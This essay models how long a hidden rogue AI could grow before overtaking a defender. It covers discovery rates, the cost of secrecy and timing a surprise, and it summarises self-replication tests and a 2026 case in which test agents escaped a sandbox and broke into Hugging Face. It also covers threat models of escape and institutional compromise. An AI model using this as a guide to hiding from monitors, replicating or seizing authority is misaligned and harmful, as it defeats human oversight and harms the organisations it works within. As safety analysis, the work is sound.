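The time a defender can hold out grows only with the logarithm of its initial lead. A defender that started 10,000 times stronger would hold out for about 40 months instead of 30. It could gain the same ten months by keeping the original lead and doubling its strength every four months instead of every six. Most of the gap also closes late. After 15 of the original 30 months, the attacker has only about 3% of the defender's strength.

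### Staying hidden

Let h be the monthly rate of discovery, and suppose for now that it is constant, so an attacker still hidden at the start of the thirtieth month is as likely to be found that month as it was in the first. The probability that the attacker stays hidden for t months is then exp(−ht). At a rate of 5% a month, the attacker has an even chance of staying hidden for about 14 months.

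If the defender needs three months to respond, it has to notice the attacker by about month 27, when the attacker is half as strong as the defender. The chance that nobody has noticed the attacker by then is exp(−0.05 × 26.9), or about 26%. So a defender that starts with a thousandfold lead loses it about one time in four, even though it would have defeated any attacker it found in time.

To cut the attacker's chance from 26% to 5%, the defender needs a discovery rate of ln(20)/26.9, or about 11% a month, which is slightly more than double the original rate. A faster response helps much less in this version of the model. An instant response would lower the attacker's chance from 26% to 22%, while a six-month response would raise it to 30%.

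A defender can use the same figures to work out how much finding nothing should lower its estimate that a hidden attacker exists. Suppose its initial estimate was 20%. After 27 months without a discovery, at a discovery rate of 5%, Bayes' rule lowers this to (0.2 × 0.26)/(0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8), or about 6%. If the discovery rate were only 1%, the estimate would fall only to 16%. In both cases the attacker is less likely to exist than the defender first thought, but if it does exist, it is now three months from catching up.

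### What secrecy costs the attacker

A hidden attacker can't grow as fast as an open one. It has to avoid large purchases, leave some of the machines it controls idle and pass up resources that somebody is watching. Suppose this lengthens its doubling time from two months to four. Catching up then takes about 120 months, and at a discovery rate of 5% a month, its chance of staying hidden long enough falls to about 0.3%.

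| The attacker doubles every | It catches up after | Chance of staying hidden long enough at 5% a month | Discovery rate at which the chance would be 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 30 months | 26% | 5% |
| 3 months | 60 months | 6% | 2.4% |
| 4 months | 120 months | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 6 months | never | 0% | none |

The slowdown delays the attacker so much because the defender is growing too. Halving the attacker's growth rate cuts the difference between the two rates to a quarter, from 0.231 to 0.058, which quadruples the time the attacker needs. If the defender were not growing, the same slowdown would only double the time, from 20 months to 40.

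An attacker might still choose to grow slowly if that made it much harder to find. Based on the last column, going from a two-month to a four-month doubling time helps the attacker only if it cuts the discovery rate by a factor of more than four. The attacker can also drop its cover once discovery would come too late to stop it, much as Germany did in 1935, and grow at full speed from then on. In this model, that raises the slow attacker's chance only from 0.3% to 0.5%, because nearly all the risk of discovery comes in the years before it drops its cover.

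Measures that slow a hidden attacker's growth can therefore help the defender even if they catch nobody. The defender also benefits from its own growth, but b must exclude any improvement the attacker can also use.

### When size gives the attacker away

The attacker in this model grows to more than 30,000 times its original size by month 30, so a constant discovery rate is hard to justify. More machines mean more bills and more owners who might investigate. The simplest alternative is to make the discovery rate proportional to size, h = cA(t), where c is a constant.

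Because the rate now changes every month, the risk has to be added up over time. Integrating cA(0)e^(at) from the start to time T gives a total of

c(A(T) − A(0)) / a,

and the chance of staying hidden is e raised to minus this total. It is easy to go wrong here. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modeled how long a group can keep a secret, and his first formula was valid only for a constant rate of exposure. He replaced it with an integral in a *Correction* (2016). In the example here, multiplying the final rate by the whole period would overstate the total risk about ninefold.

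The fraction has size in the numerator and growth rate in the denominator. Suppose an attacker starts at size 1 and must reach 1,000, with c at 0.01% a month. If it doubles every two months, the total is 0.29 and it has a 75% chance of staying hidden. If it doubles every four months, it spends twice as long at each size, so the total rises to 0.58 and the chance falls to 56%. Slower growth lengthens the attacker's exposure, so it helps the attacker only if it lowers c by a larger proportion than it lowers a.

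Medical statisticians use the same structure for tumors. *Estimating latent, dynamic processes of breast cancer tumour growth* (Gasparini and Humphreys, 2022) models a tumor that grows exponentially. Without screening, the rate at which symptoms lead to a diagnosis is proportional to the tumor's volume. The model also includes a starting phase in which nobody can detect the tumor, while it grows from 0.01 to 0.5 millimeters in diameter, a 125,000-fold increase in volume. A rogue AI might also have a phase in which it was too small for anyone to notice, and it could grow during that phase without risking detection.

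In the formula for size at diagnosis from *Optimizing breast cancer screening strategies for women with different BMI levels*, a simulation for Ghana, average size at discovery equals a/c, apart from the starting size. By the same formula, an attacker that grows twice as fast would be about twice as large when found. The researchers can estimate their constants from the records of many diagnosed patients, but nobody has such records for hidden AI systems. Unlike a tumor, a hidden AI system could also study the defender and change its behavior.

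Linking discovery to size also makes response time matter more, because with exponential growth about half of the total risk of discovery falls within the attacker's last doubling. Suppose c is set so that the attacker in the main example again has a 26% chance with a three-month response time. Its discovery rate is then about 0.004% a month at the start and 47% by month 27. The attacker's chance would fall to about 2% if the defender could respond instantly and rise to 62% if the defender needed six months. A defender that expects to notice only large attackers should therefore put much more effort into responding quickly than the constant-rate model suggests.

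The value of c depends on how the secret gets exposed. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* applies Grimes's approach, which is based on the number of people involved. Each conspirator has a tiny chance p of exposing the secret in any period, so with N conspirators the rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or roughly pN when pN is small. For a rogue AI, N would include its human helpers but probably not its copies. Grimes estimated his parameters from scandals that had come to light. That sample excludes secrets that never came out, which probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

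### The assumptions that drive the results

The model's most optimistic assumption about discovery is that every attacker faces the same rate. If half of all possible attackers instead face a rate of 10% a month and the other half use methods that nobody is equipped to notice, the average rate at the start is still 5%. But the chance of staying hidden for 27 months rises from 26% to 53%, because the second half are never discovered. A defender that calculated its discovery rate from the intruders it had caught would never learn of this problem.

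In the model, discovery also ends the contest if at least three months remain. A surviving copy or a mistaken attribution would lower the effective discovery rate.

The assumption of steady growth favors the attacker. Doubling every two months for 30 months requires machines, money or skills that do not run out, and an attacker whose growth stopped at a tenth of the defender's strength would never catch up. Routine resets could also set the attacker back, even if nobody knew it was there. Game theorists study this possibility in a game called FlipIt.

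The assumption that the attacker needs equal strength to win is arbitrary. If surprise let the attacker win with a tenth of the defender's strength, the attacker would need about 20 months to prepare, and its chance of success at the constant 5% rate would be 43%. If the attacker needed three times the defender's strength, because defense is the stronger form of war, its chance would be about 21%.

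Whether growing quickly helps the attacker also depends on what people notice. If they notice what the attacker already holds, as in the formula above, speed helps. If they instead notice each new acquisition, the total risk of detection depends only on how much the attacker acquires, not how fast. If sudden jumps attract more attention than steady gains, slow growth is safer. Whether a patient AI or a hasty one would be harder to catch is therefore an empirical question.

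### Saving a surprise for the right moment

The attacker in this model waits because it is growing. An attacker with a fixed capability can also have reason to wait, because using the capability may reveal it. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied governments that hold a double agent, a broken enemy code or a new weapon. Such a government can use the resource now and risk losing it, or save it for a more important event. Axelrod proves that in a model of this type the best policy is to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold, then use the resource.

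He illustrates the rule with a die. His values match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can either roll again or stop and collect $3 for every spot. On average, a player who always accepts the first roll makes $7, and one who holds out for a three or better makes $8.25, the best result. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls cost more than the prize.

The threshold depends on how the risk arises. In a footnote, Axelrod considers a resource whose risk is constant per year instead of per event. Important events are rare in peacetime, so the resource is at risk for a long time between them. A holder that expects a long peace therefore has reason to use the resource early, for example to influence the other side's defense spending. The constant h in the growth model is a risk of this kind. It gives a hidden attacker reason to act early, and only growth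 or the prospect of much higher stakes gives it reason to wait.

Axelrod also suggests that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise. This could happen if a defender comes to trust an instrument so much that deceiving it becomes worthwhile for an opponent. New monitoring would then raise the measured discovery rate on ordinary days but fail when the stakes were high.

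Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to computer attacks. Stakes are how much the present situation matters to the attacker, who knows today's stakes but only the likely distribution of future ones. Persistence, P, is the probability that an unused resource will still work in the next period, say a year later. Stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work if the attacker uses it now. If the attacker acts whenever the stakes s reach a threshold T, and G(T) is its average gain when it acts, the resource is worth

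V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)],

where w discounts future gains. The attacker picks the threshold that makes V largest. High persistence favors patience, because waiting costs little. High stealth favors early use, because the attacker can probably use the resource again.

In the main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any number from one to six, w is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. An attacker with 10% persistence should act at once whatever the stakes, while one with 100% persistence should wait until the stakes reach at least four. A discovery rate of 5% a month corresponds to a yearly persistence of about 55%, at which the attacker should act on anything above a one. If the possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same attacker should wait when they are 1 or 2. Rare, very large stakes make waiting more worthwhile, and a rogue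 AI that wanted one decisive takeover would have stakes of that kind.

Persistence below 100% measures one way time helps the defender, which is that flaws get repaired for unrelated reasons. This effect can be small. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that over three years researchers independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers.

Axelrod and Iliev's best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They judge its persistence low, because it relied on four previously unknown software flaws and repairing any of them could have weakened it. They judge its stealth fairly high and the stakes very high. In their model, all three values favor prompt use. This is a weak test of the model because they assigned the values after the event and the model has enough adjustable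 quantities to fit many outcomes.

Stuxnet is better evidence that secrecy can limit the damage an attacker does. Its designers could have wrecked the centrifuges outright, but they made some of them speed up in short, damaging bursts and kept the change off the control panel. The worm escaped detection for 17 months, but it disabled only about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and probably delayed the program by about six months.

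Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes in this model are too poorly defined to measure and that it leaves out losses after discovery, such as diplomatic damage. In their alternative, the attacker weighs gains against losses over time. They prove that if both stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, the attacker should use the weapon immediately or never. When they let the gains rise and fall at random, later use is often best. With values meant to represent Stuxnet and large swings in the gains, immediate use was best in only about 35% of their simulations. This figure probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because Paulson and Griffin picked the best moment in each simulation after seeing how the gains had developed, which no real attacker could do.

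When waiting benefits the attacker, a defender that judges its vulnerability by the attacks it sees on ordinary days will miss the opponents with the strongest reason to hold back their capabilities.

### Acting on suspicion

A defender that fears secret growth can try to strike first. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines when this leads to war between states. It points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, which a rival can threaten to punish. If everyone can see the investment, the threat works and there is no war, because arming would only bring on the attack. Scholars had long thought that such a shift could be enough to cause a preventive war, in which the declining side attacks while it still can. If the investment may go undetected, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rivals with the result. Knowing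 this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence.

The growth model gives a rough idea of how much punishment deterrence requires. With a 26% chance of success, an attacker that weighs gains against losses will hold back only if it would lose more by being caught than about a third of what it would gain by succeeding. At an 11% discovery rate and a 5% chance of success, a loss of about a twentieth of the gain would be enough. Better detection therefore allows a smaller punishment to deter. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it anyway might think it had little to lose, so even a high discovery rate might not deter it.

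Uncertainty about future power can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states can foresee shifts in power and has them estimate future strength from past and present capabilities. It finds that models with the usual assumption predict too much war. This is reassuring about rivals that leave some record to estimate from. A defender with no record of a hidden AI would also stay calm, but its calm would be no evidence of how strong the AI had become.

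The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the standard warning against acting on suspicion. The United States and its allies invaded that March, arguing mainly that Saddam Hussein's government was hiding chemical and biological weapons and reviving its nuclear program. Iraq had concealed real weapons programs before. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 and reported no sign of a revived nuclear program, but a government that expects concealment can take a failed search as proof of good hiding. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. The war killed well over 100,000 people, and American troops stayed until 2011.

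Such mistakes are a normal result of acting on small probabilities. The defender that still saw a 6% chance of a hidden attacker after 27 quiet months would make about 15 mistaken strikes for each justified one if it struck at that level of suspicion. That could still be worthwhile if each strike did little harm and missing an attacker meant losing everything, but invading a country always does serious harm.

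Against a suspected rogue AI, the nearest equivalent would be to switch off large numbers of machines, which would do great harm to the people who depend on them. If some of the machines were in another country, its government might see the attempt as an act of war. The American government knew where Iraq was, but a defender that suspected an undiscovered AI would have to choose which machines to switch off, and an AI with copies elsewhere would survive a wrong choice.

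## What a rogue AI could build up unseen

Clausewitz thought large preparations were hard to hide because armies need bulky supplies. Today's AI models also need bulky equipment, since they run on specialized chips that are expensive and usually belong to somebody else. But passwords, stolen files and knowledge take up almost no room. How much a rogue AI could gather unnoticed depends on which of these resources it needs, and on whether it has left its developer's machines or still works where people trust it.

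### Outside the developer, or inside an institution

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists to work out how outsiders might detect an AI system that nobody controls. In the first of its two threat models, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money, labor and other resources. In the paper's scenario, an agent inside an AI company's research systems faces an evaluation that may lead the company to modify it or shut it down. Over several weeks, the agent obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and places copies of itself outside the company. By the time researchers notice the unusual consumption and try to isolate the agent, several copies are already running elsewhere.

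In the second threat model, institutional compromise, the AI stays where it was deployed. A defense ministry puts it in charge of supplies and gives it access to inventories, purchasing, transport and budgets. As it pursues its efficiency targets, it starts making purchases that commanders did not intend, and gives explanations that satisfy anyone who asks. After six months, the ministry can no longer override it without disrupting operations. The ministry discovers the weakness only in combat, when forward positions run short of supplies.

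Unlike the escaped agent, which hides its existence, the ministry's system hides at most how it uses its authority. It may have no hidden aim, since Bollinger and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between its targets and the ministry's interests. It fits the definition of a rogue AI only loosely, and it isn't preparing an attack. But an AI that was preparing one could gather the same authority in the same way, and the paperwork would look the same to the ministry.

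Bollinger and colleagues judge that today's AI systems already have the abilities needed for institutional compromise but have not fully demonstrated those needed for an escape. When they published in June 2026, they had no confirmed incident to check either model against. Their closest example of institutional compromise is from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was assigned a routine bug fix but deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The incident shows how much authority companies give such agents, but it is poor evidence about what an AI could build up unnoticed, because the outage was obvious.

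### What it could accumulate

Each running copy of a model ties up chips, and whoever owns or pays for them may notice a large file arriving, a busy processor or a higher bill. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a model of about 119 gigabytes that ran on two high-end chips. Renting both chips costs $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,700 to $5,800 a month for one copy. Copying the model took only 30 to 60 minutes. A handful of copies could therefore appear quickly, and they could go unnoticed at companies that work with AI, which move and run large models all the time. A thousand copies would cost $4 million to $6 million a month, and somebody would notice the missing money or machines. Inside an institution, extra copies would be billed to the institution's own account, and managers might welcome the rising bill as a sign that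 staff were using the system.

Gathering more compute, for instance to train models, leaves the same traces on a larger scale. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A chip shortage leaves owners with fewer idle chips and more reason to watch them, but it also makes one more eager customer less noticeable. Compute is the hardest asset to gather both quickly and quietly, which is why proposals for keeping records concentrate on chips.

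Money leaves records with banks, payment firms and customers, but most of those records would look normal if an AI earned the money through ordinary work. Bollinger and colleagues cite a project in which an agent built a phone app and published it in Apple's store for about $1,000. A human intervened only once, and that proved unnecessary. The agent also made up a phone number instead of asking for the right one, and the researchers noticed only when they read its logs afterward. An AI could therefore build up small sums unnoticed, but it could hardly build up large sums quickly without drawing attention. If $10,000 doubled every two months, the fast rate in the growth model, it would become about $330 million after 30 months, and a business growing that fast would attract tax officials, journalists and competitors.

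Access to other systems, such as passwords, accounts and knowledge of unrepaired flaws, needs no chips and takes almost no resources to keep. Acquiring it can leave traces in login records and network logs, but defenders can see little more until the AI uses it. Access expires as owners change passwords, close accounts and repair software. An AI that gained ten points of access a month and lost 10% of its stock each month would never hold more than 100. To hold more, it would have to acquire them faster, which would leave more traces. Inside an institution, the AI could ask for permissions, and the trace would be a file of approvals that each looked reasonable. Bollinger and colleagues add that as agents prove useful, people check their work less and hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

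Of the things a rogue AI could build up, knowledge can grow fastest and leave the fewest visible signs, because reading and reasoning look like any other use of a computer. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory write that an AI system could, in minutes and for a few hundred dollars, generate and test a thousand new algorithms for factoring numbers, a problem important for breaking codes. They don't show the calculation. The example also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can immediately check whether such an algorithm works. Learning about factories, organisms or particular people often takes experiments or contacts, which other people can notice.

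A hidden AI could get a better model by training one, which takes an enormous amount of compute, or by downloading one in a few hours. Which method it depends on largely determines whether its abilities keep up with everyone else's.

An AI could gain access and knowledge before acquiring chips. Like Germany's secret prototypes, these assets would let it expand quickly later. If every copy could make another each hour, one copy would become about a thousand in ten hours. People would notice, but they would have hours rather than months to respond. The weak point is the assumption that the AI can get into a thousand suitable machines.

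### What tests of self-replication have found

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its "rogue replication" threat model, which treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Air and colleagues recount how AI companies have since given this ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. AI models became better at autonomous replication over the same period.

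The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to test AI models on the steps of self-replication. These include obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining compute, copying the model onto it and keeping access to it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining compute and money, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

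These tasks are simplified, and a rogue AI would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If it had to pass four stages, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would pass all four about 13% of the time. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence at once. They instructed an agent to break into a target server and install a working copy of a model there. Open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their developers don't release the parameters, so they installed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B instead. A run counted as a success once the new copy answered a query.

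| Model doing the work | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the server | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 33% of runs. Claude Opus 4 could already break into the server every time, so later Claude models improved only at installing the copy, the stage at which AISI had found earlier models weak. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate to 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B had 48 runs, so its true rate could plausibly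 lie anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one machine to the next three times, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. A population of such copies would grow only if each copy made more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removed it. At a 33% success rate, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable servers on average. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded only about 6% of the time on the third server of a chain, and at that rate each copy would have to attack 16 or 17.

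The experiment made suitable servers easy to find and break into. The researchers built the targets, gave each one a single easy flaw, left out ordinary defenses such as intrusion detection, and told the agent which server to attack. Few servers on the internet have the necessary chips, and Air and colleagues think finding ones an AI could reach and break into is probably the main obstacle. But they did not train any model for the task or tune their software to a particular model, so a determined user may be able to achieve higher success rates than they did.

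Nobody was trying to find and delete the copies, so the results don't show how long a copy would last if someone were. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test closer to that situation, in which an automated process periodically shuts down running services while the agent works.

A model that can replicate won't necessarily try to. AISI found no spontaneous attempts, but Air and colleagues mention an experiment in which over half of the tested models tried when they had a cluster of computers available and were under pressure to keep a service running. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful abilities and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. The product correlated at 0.84 with how often the models completed a risky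 objective undetected by the monitor in simulations. Part of this correlation is expected because the scores and the simulations draw on the same list of behaviors. But ability alone did not explain the results, since GPT-5.2 failed less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents already at work inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially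 within months. The companies could withdraw without public notice and could have information removed, which may have made the published account milder.

METR's case combines the two threat models, because the company knows and trusts the original agents but does not know about the deployment they start.

### Whether a hidden AI falls behind

Running more copies of an escaped model gets more work done but doesn't make the model smarter. Its parameters stay the same unless it can train further, while AI companies keep releasing better models, which defenders can use to find software flaws and search logs. A copy that cannot train therefore falls further behind those models every month, however well it hides. Delay may favor the defender even if the copy is collecting other assets in the meantime.

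An escaped model would quickly fall behind newer ones. In May 2025, an escaped copy of Claude Opus 4 would have been as good as any Claude model in the Palisade test. Nine months later, it would have been far behind Opus 4.6, which had a success rate of 81% compared with 6% for Opus 4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 the following April. A thousand copies of an older model could still do a lot of routine work, but they would be increasingly unlikely to find something the defender's models had missed.

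An escaped AI does not have to keep using its own parameters, because it can download an open-weight model. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. In April, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which scored 152, about level with GPT-5. A copy of GPT-5 that escaped in August 2025 could therefore have switched to a free model of similar quality eight months later, and its stolen parameters would no longer have given it any advantage.

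The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber abilities, which probably matter more to a hidden attacker than the general average. The AI newsletter Interconnects reports a lag of three to seven months on the general index since the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, but warns that the tests run the models with simpler software than people use in practice.

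If open-weight models stay a constant distance behind the defender's models, a hidden AI that keeps switching to new ones stops falling further behind but never catches up. Switching removes one reason for it to act soon, but any gain on the defender would have to come from copies, money or access.

Switching to a larger model also takes more hardware. Qwen3.5-122B's 122 billion parameters take up about one byte each and fit on two 80-gigabyte chips. Huang and colleagues list Kimi K2.5 at a trillion parameters, which at the same ratio would need about 13 such chips. Compression would reduce that number, and smaller models are improving. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded in 13% of runs on a single chip, while its predecessor of the same size never succeeded. Still, a hidden AI that wanted the best open-weight model would need to obtain and hide more hardware for each copy.

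A new model might also lack the aim that made the first one rogue. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs on the first server and in 327 of 421 on the third. Such refusals are weak protection, because they were inconsistent and, as AISI notes, basic techniques can remove them from open-weight models with few resources. But a rogue AI that relied on a stronger model would have to control a system more capable than itself, and its own developer had already failed to control it, even though it may have been less capable than its overseers.

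A defender can download and test the same public models to estimate how capable such an AI could be, without knowing whether one exists. A hidden AI could avoid the lag by renting access to a frontier model, but then every request would pass through the provider's computers, where Bollinger and colleagues see one of the best chances of detection.

The owner of an AI inside an institution will probably upgrade it. The upgrade may remove the old model and whatever aims it had, but the successor inherits the permissions the old model collected.

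### Whether it could improve itself in secret

To overtake the public frontier, a hidden AI would have to improve its models faster than AI companies improve theirs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study when AI progress could speed up without more outside inputs such as researchers and training compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. A hidden AI would face much the same constraint, since it could not easily obtain more of these inputs.

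Their basic model has two feedback loops. Existing algorithms affect how hard it is to find further improvements, and they also make AI more capable, which helps it find those improvements. An elasticity measures the strength of each link, as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ the speed at which it improves, and C the capability of the AI. Acceleration sustains itself if

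ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first elasticity is 0.4, the second is 0.8 and the third is 0.5. The total is then 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8, so the growth rate falls over time unless somebody adds researchers or chips. If AI became so useful for research that the second elasticity rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the available data that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They stress how uncertain both figures are. They also see signs that the gain has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

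Both figures describe companies with many chips and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list human labor, data and several kinds of compute as possible bottlenecks, and a hidden AI would probably run into all of them sooner. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. If a high-end chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, that is about 4 million chip-hours, which would take 1,000 chips five and a half months or 50 chips nine years. Renting the chips at the prices in the Palisade experiment would cost $10 million to $16 million, not counting failed attempts.

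Better algorithms reduce the time needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. A hidden AI could benefit from published research without doing any of its own, but so could everyone else.

Smaller improvements are easier to make in secret. An AI could adapt an open-weight model with far less compute than training one from scratch would take, or improve the software that lets the model use tools and split up long tasks. In late 2024, according to AISI, the best software of this kind raised the average success rate on a set of programming problems by almost 40%. But an AI can easily measure its progress on programming problems without anyone noticing, and such gains may not carry over to other work. Cunningham and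 colleagues similarly distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, and warn that AI could improve at AI research tasks without improving much at anything else.

Covert self-improvement on a scale that could overtake the frontier is unlikely on scattered or stolen machines, because by the time an AI could do it there, AI companies would probably have equally capable AIs with far more chips. It is more plausible inside an AI company, where large training runs are routine and AI already does part of the research. A rogue AI there would have to hide only its use of some chips or its influence on the next model, not the chips themselves. Progress at the frontier would then no longer leave the rogue AI behind.

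## How long unauthorized activity goes unnoticed

Several incidents in 2026 give a first idea of how long an AI company can overlook unauthorized activity by AI agents on its own machines.

Four events limit the time an intruder has: notice, when somebody sees that something is wrong; attribution, when somebody works out who is behind it; containment, when somebody stops it; and disclosure, when those who know tell the public. These events can come in any order, so all four intervals below are measured from the start of the activity. The interval to notice is the detection delay. The interval to disclosure matters because other possible victims can check their own systems only once they know what to look for.

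### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into it while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, but they could all install software from a shared package store called Artifactory.

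According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the message board and the internet access around that time, about 36 days after the first file was written, but the agents kept running.

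On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. The next day responders discovered that agents had made themselves administrators of it, so the responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

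In the growth model above, discovery ended the contest as long as the defender had time to respond. OpenAI noticed something around May 26, on June 27, on July 5 and on July 19, but only the July 19 discovery led it to shut the test down for good. If one in four discoveries typically led to a permanent shutdown, a discovery rate of 5% a month would end the contest at a rate of only 1.25% a month.

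The intrusion itself was fast. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. At 4:38 a.m. on July 11, a Hugging Face server opened a dataset that an agent had rigged, and returned secrets from its own memory and settings. Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server that afternoon, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

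Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13. The last action it could recover took place at 2:14 p.m. that day, about 58 hours after the first secrets leaked, according to its timeline as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face says an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged the compromise. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that several security tools had produced signals during the attack and nobody had put them together in time.

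When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, nobody yet knew whose agents had broken in. The disclosure attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model. The company considered whether this was a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. The agents were in fact running in a developer's own test.

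OpenAI did not suspect that it was the source of the attack either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The July 19 alarm concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, and its staff at first saw no link to Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already replaced the credentials because its attacker had used them.

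Reuters, in a report The Straits Times published as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, dated the first escape attempts to about July 9 and the intrusion to July 11 to 13, and said OpenAI realized its role only after July 16. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. Its August 26 technical report confirms the dates of the intrusion and the late realization, but puts the renewed internet access a day earlier than Reuters did. Each fuller account has also lengthened the delay by moving the start of the activity earlier. OpenAI's August 5 talk at the Black Hat security conference began with a training run in May, and the technical report dates the first unauthorized file to April 20.

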